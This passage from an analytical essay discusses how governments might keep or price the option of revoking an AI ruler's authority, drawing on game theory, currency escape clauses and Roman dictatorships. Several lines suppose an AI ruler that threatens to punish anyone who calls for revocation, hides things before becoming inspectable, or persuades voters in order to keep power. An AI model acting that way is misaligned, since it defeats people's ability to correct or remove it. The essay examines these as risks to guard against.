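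For the same reason, two suspicious programs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues described this pair to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% expected the programs to defect. No opponent can exploit the suspicious program, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other will cooperate too.

In Obstfeld's game between two traders, both outcomes are possible and something outside the game has to decide between them. Here each pair of programs has only one outcome, which depends on whether the programs look for a proof of defection or a proof of cooperation. Suppose that governments use AI systems to decide whether to keep obeying the ruling AI, and let one another inspect those systems. The arrangement could collapse if each system's policy is to stay unless the others are about to leave, even though that policy sounds loyal. It could hold together if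 each system stays only after confirming that the others will stay.

Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become transparent to make this change beforehand. They draft a statement that two institutions could sign after inspecting each other. It would contain no penalties, and would work only because each side's rules require it to cooperate once it knows the other will. The advice is more speculative than the theorem, which covers programs that reason by formal proof. Governments and most current AI systems don't reason that way.

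In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that future AIs will find one another easy to read. If they resemble today's large neural networks, they may be as opaque to each other as they are to us. Even an AI that rebuilt itself to be readable could first have hidden something in the outside world.

Leskelä considers two substitutes. Several AIs could together build a much more powerful one to check whether they meant their promises, though running it might take more resources than the promises were worth. They could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many parts, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C can make agreements through B.

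Neither substitute works well for a ruler that is more capable than everyone else. An arbitrator able to confirm that the ruler would accept revocation would have to be more powerful than the ruler, and people would then need a reason to trust the arbitrator. Making the ruler's promises more believable would also make its threats more believable, since an AI that could bind itself to step down after a vote could also bind itself to punish anyone who called for one.

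### Closing, pricing or limiting the exit

If nobody could revoke the AI's authority, there would be no reason to bet on revocation. But governments would have to convince one another that revocation was impossible. Patell and Guest consider a similar guarantee, in which the United States would build only AI systems that could not or would not help it destroy other countries. Rivals would have to check every system they knew about and be sure that no secret ones existed. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. A guarantee that met these conditions could preserve bad principles as firmly as good ones. For AI rule, it would also remove the protection that revocation offers against a bad AI.

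Raising the penalty for exit leaves that protection in place, but a penalty that is large enough today may be too small later. Suppose a country pays a deposit of 100, which it forfeits if it breaks away, and would gain 60 by doing so. The deposit is enough to deter it. If AI then makes the world economy twenty times larger and the gain grows in proportion to 1,200, the deposit is no longer enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They still prefer refundable deposits to payments that a country never gets back, because a country that secretly planned to defect would be willing to make such a payment to win its rivals' trust.

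A third possibility is to allow exit only in emergencies, which Obstfeld (1991) analyses for currencies in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. In principle, a government that keeps its rate fixed in normal times and changes it after a severe shock can do better than one that always keeps it fixed or one that changes it at will. But it is hard to make the government wait for a severe shock.

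Obstfeld proposes an exit penalty that falls on the policymakers who make the decision. A penalty on the whole country would not be enough, because the policymakers' choices would still differ from what was best for everyone. For AI rule, the equivalent might be requiring a leader who triggered the emergency procedure to resign afterwards. This would make the leader hesitate to leave, but leaving would not ruin the population.

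Even the right exit cost can fail. In Obstfeld's model, the government's gain from leaving grows with the square of the sum of the devaluation people expect, a chronic shortfall in employment, and the latest shock. Suppose the exit cost is 100 and the shortfall is 2. If people expect a devaluation of 1, the government leaves only after a shock larger than 7. If they expect 5, any shock larger than 3 is enough. People's expectations can therefore cause a clause meant for rare emergencies to be used in ordinary bad years. Obstfeld finds that the result can be far worse than a permanently fixed rate. An emergency exit from AI rule could fail in the same way if governments started preparing to use it after every unpopular ruling.

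If the AI's authority expires unless people renew it, nobody has to define an emergency. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. But the Romans expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, and a superintelligence would have much less to fear from public anger than a Roman did.

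How members leave may matter more than how often they get the chance. A run happens because those who leave first do better than those who stay. If members could leave only together, after a joint vote, nobody would gain by going first. ERM ministers achieved something similar when they changed exchange rates over a weekend, while the markets were closed. Members who expected the vote to favor leaving might still start building their own systems beforehand, so the rules would have to require inspections until the votes were counted. The vote would also have to be protected from the AI, which might be persuasive enough to win it without breaking any rules.
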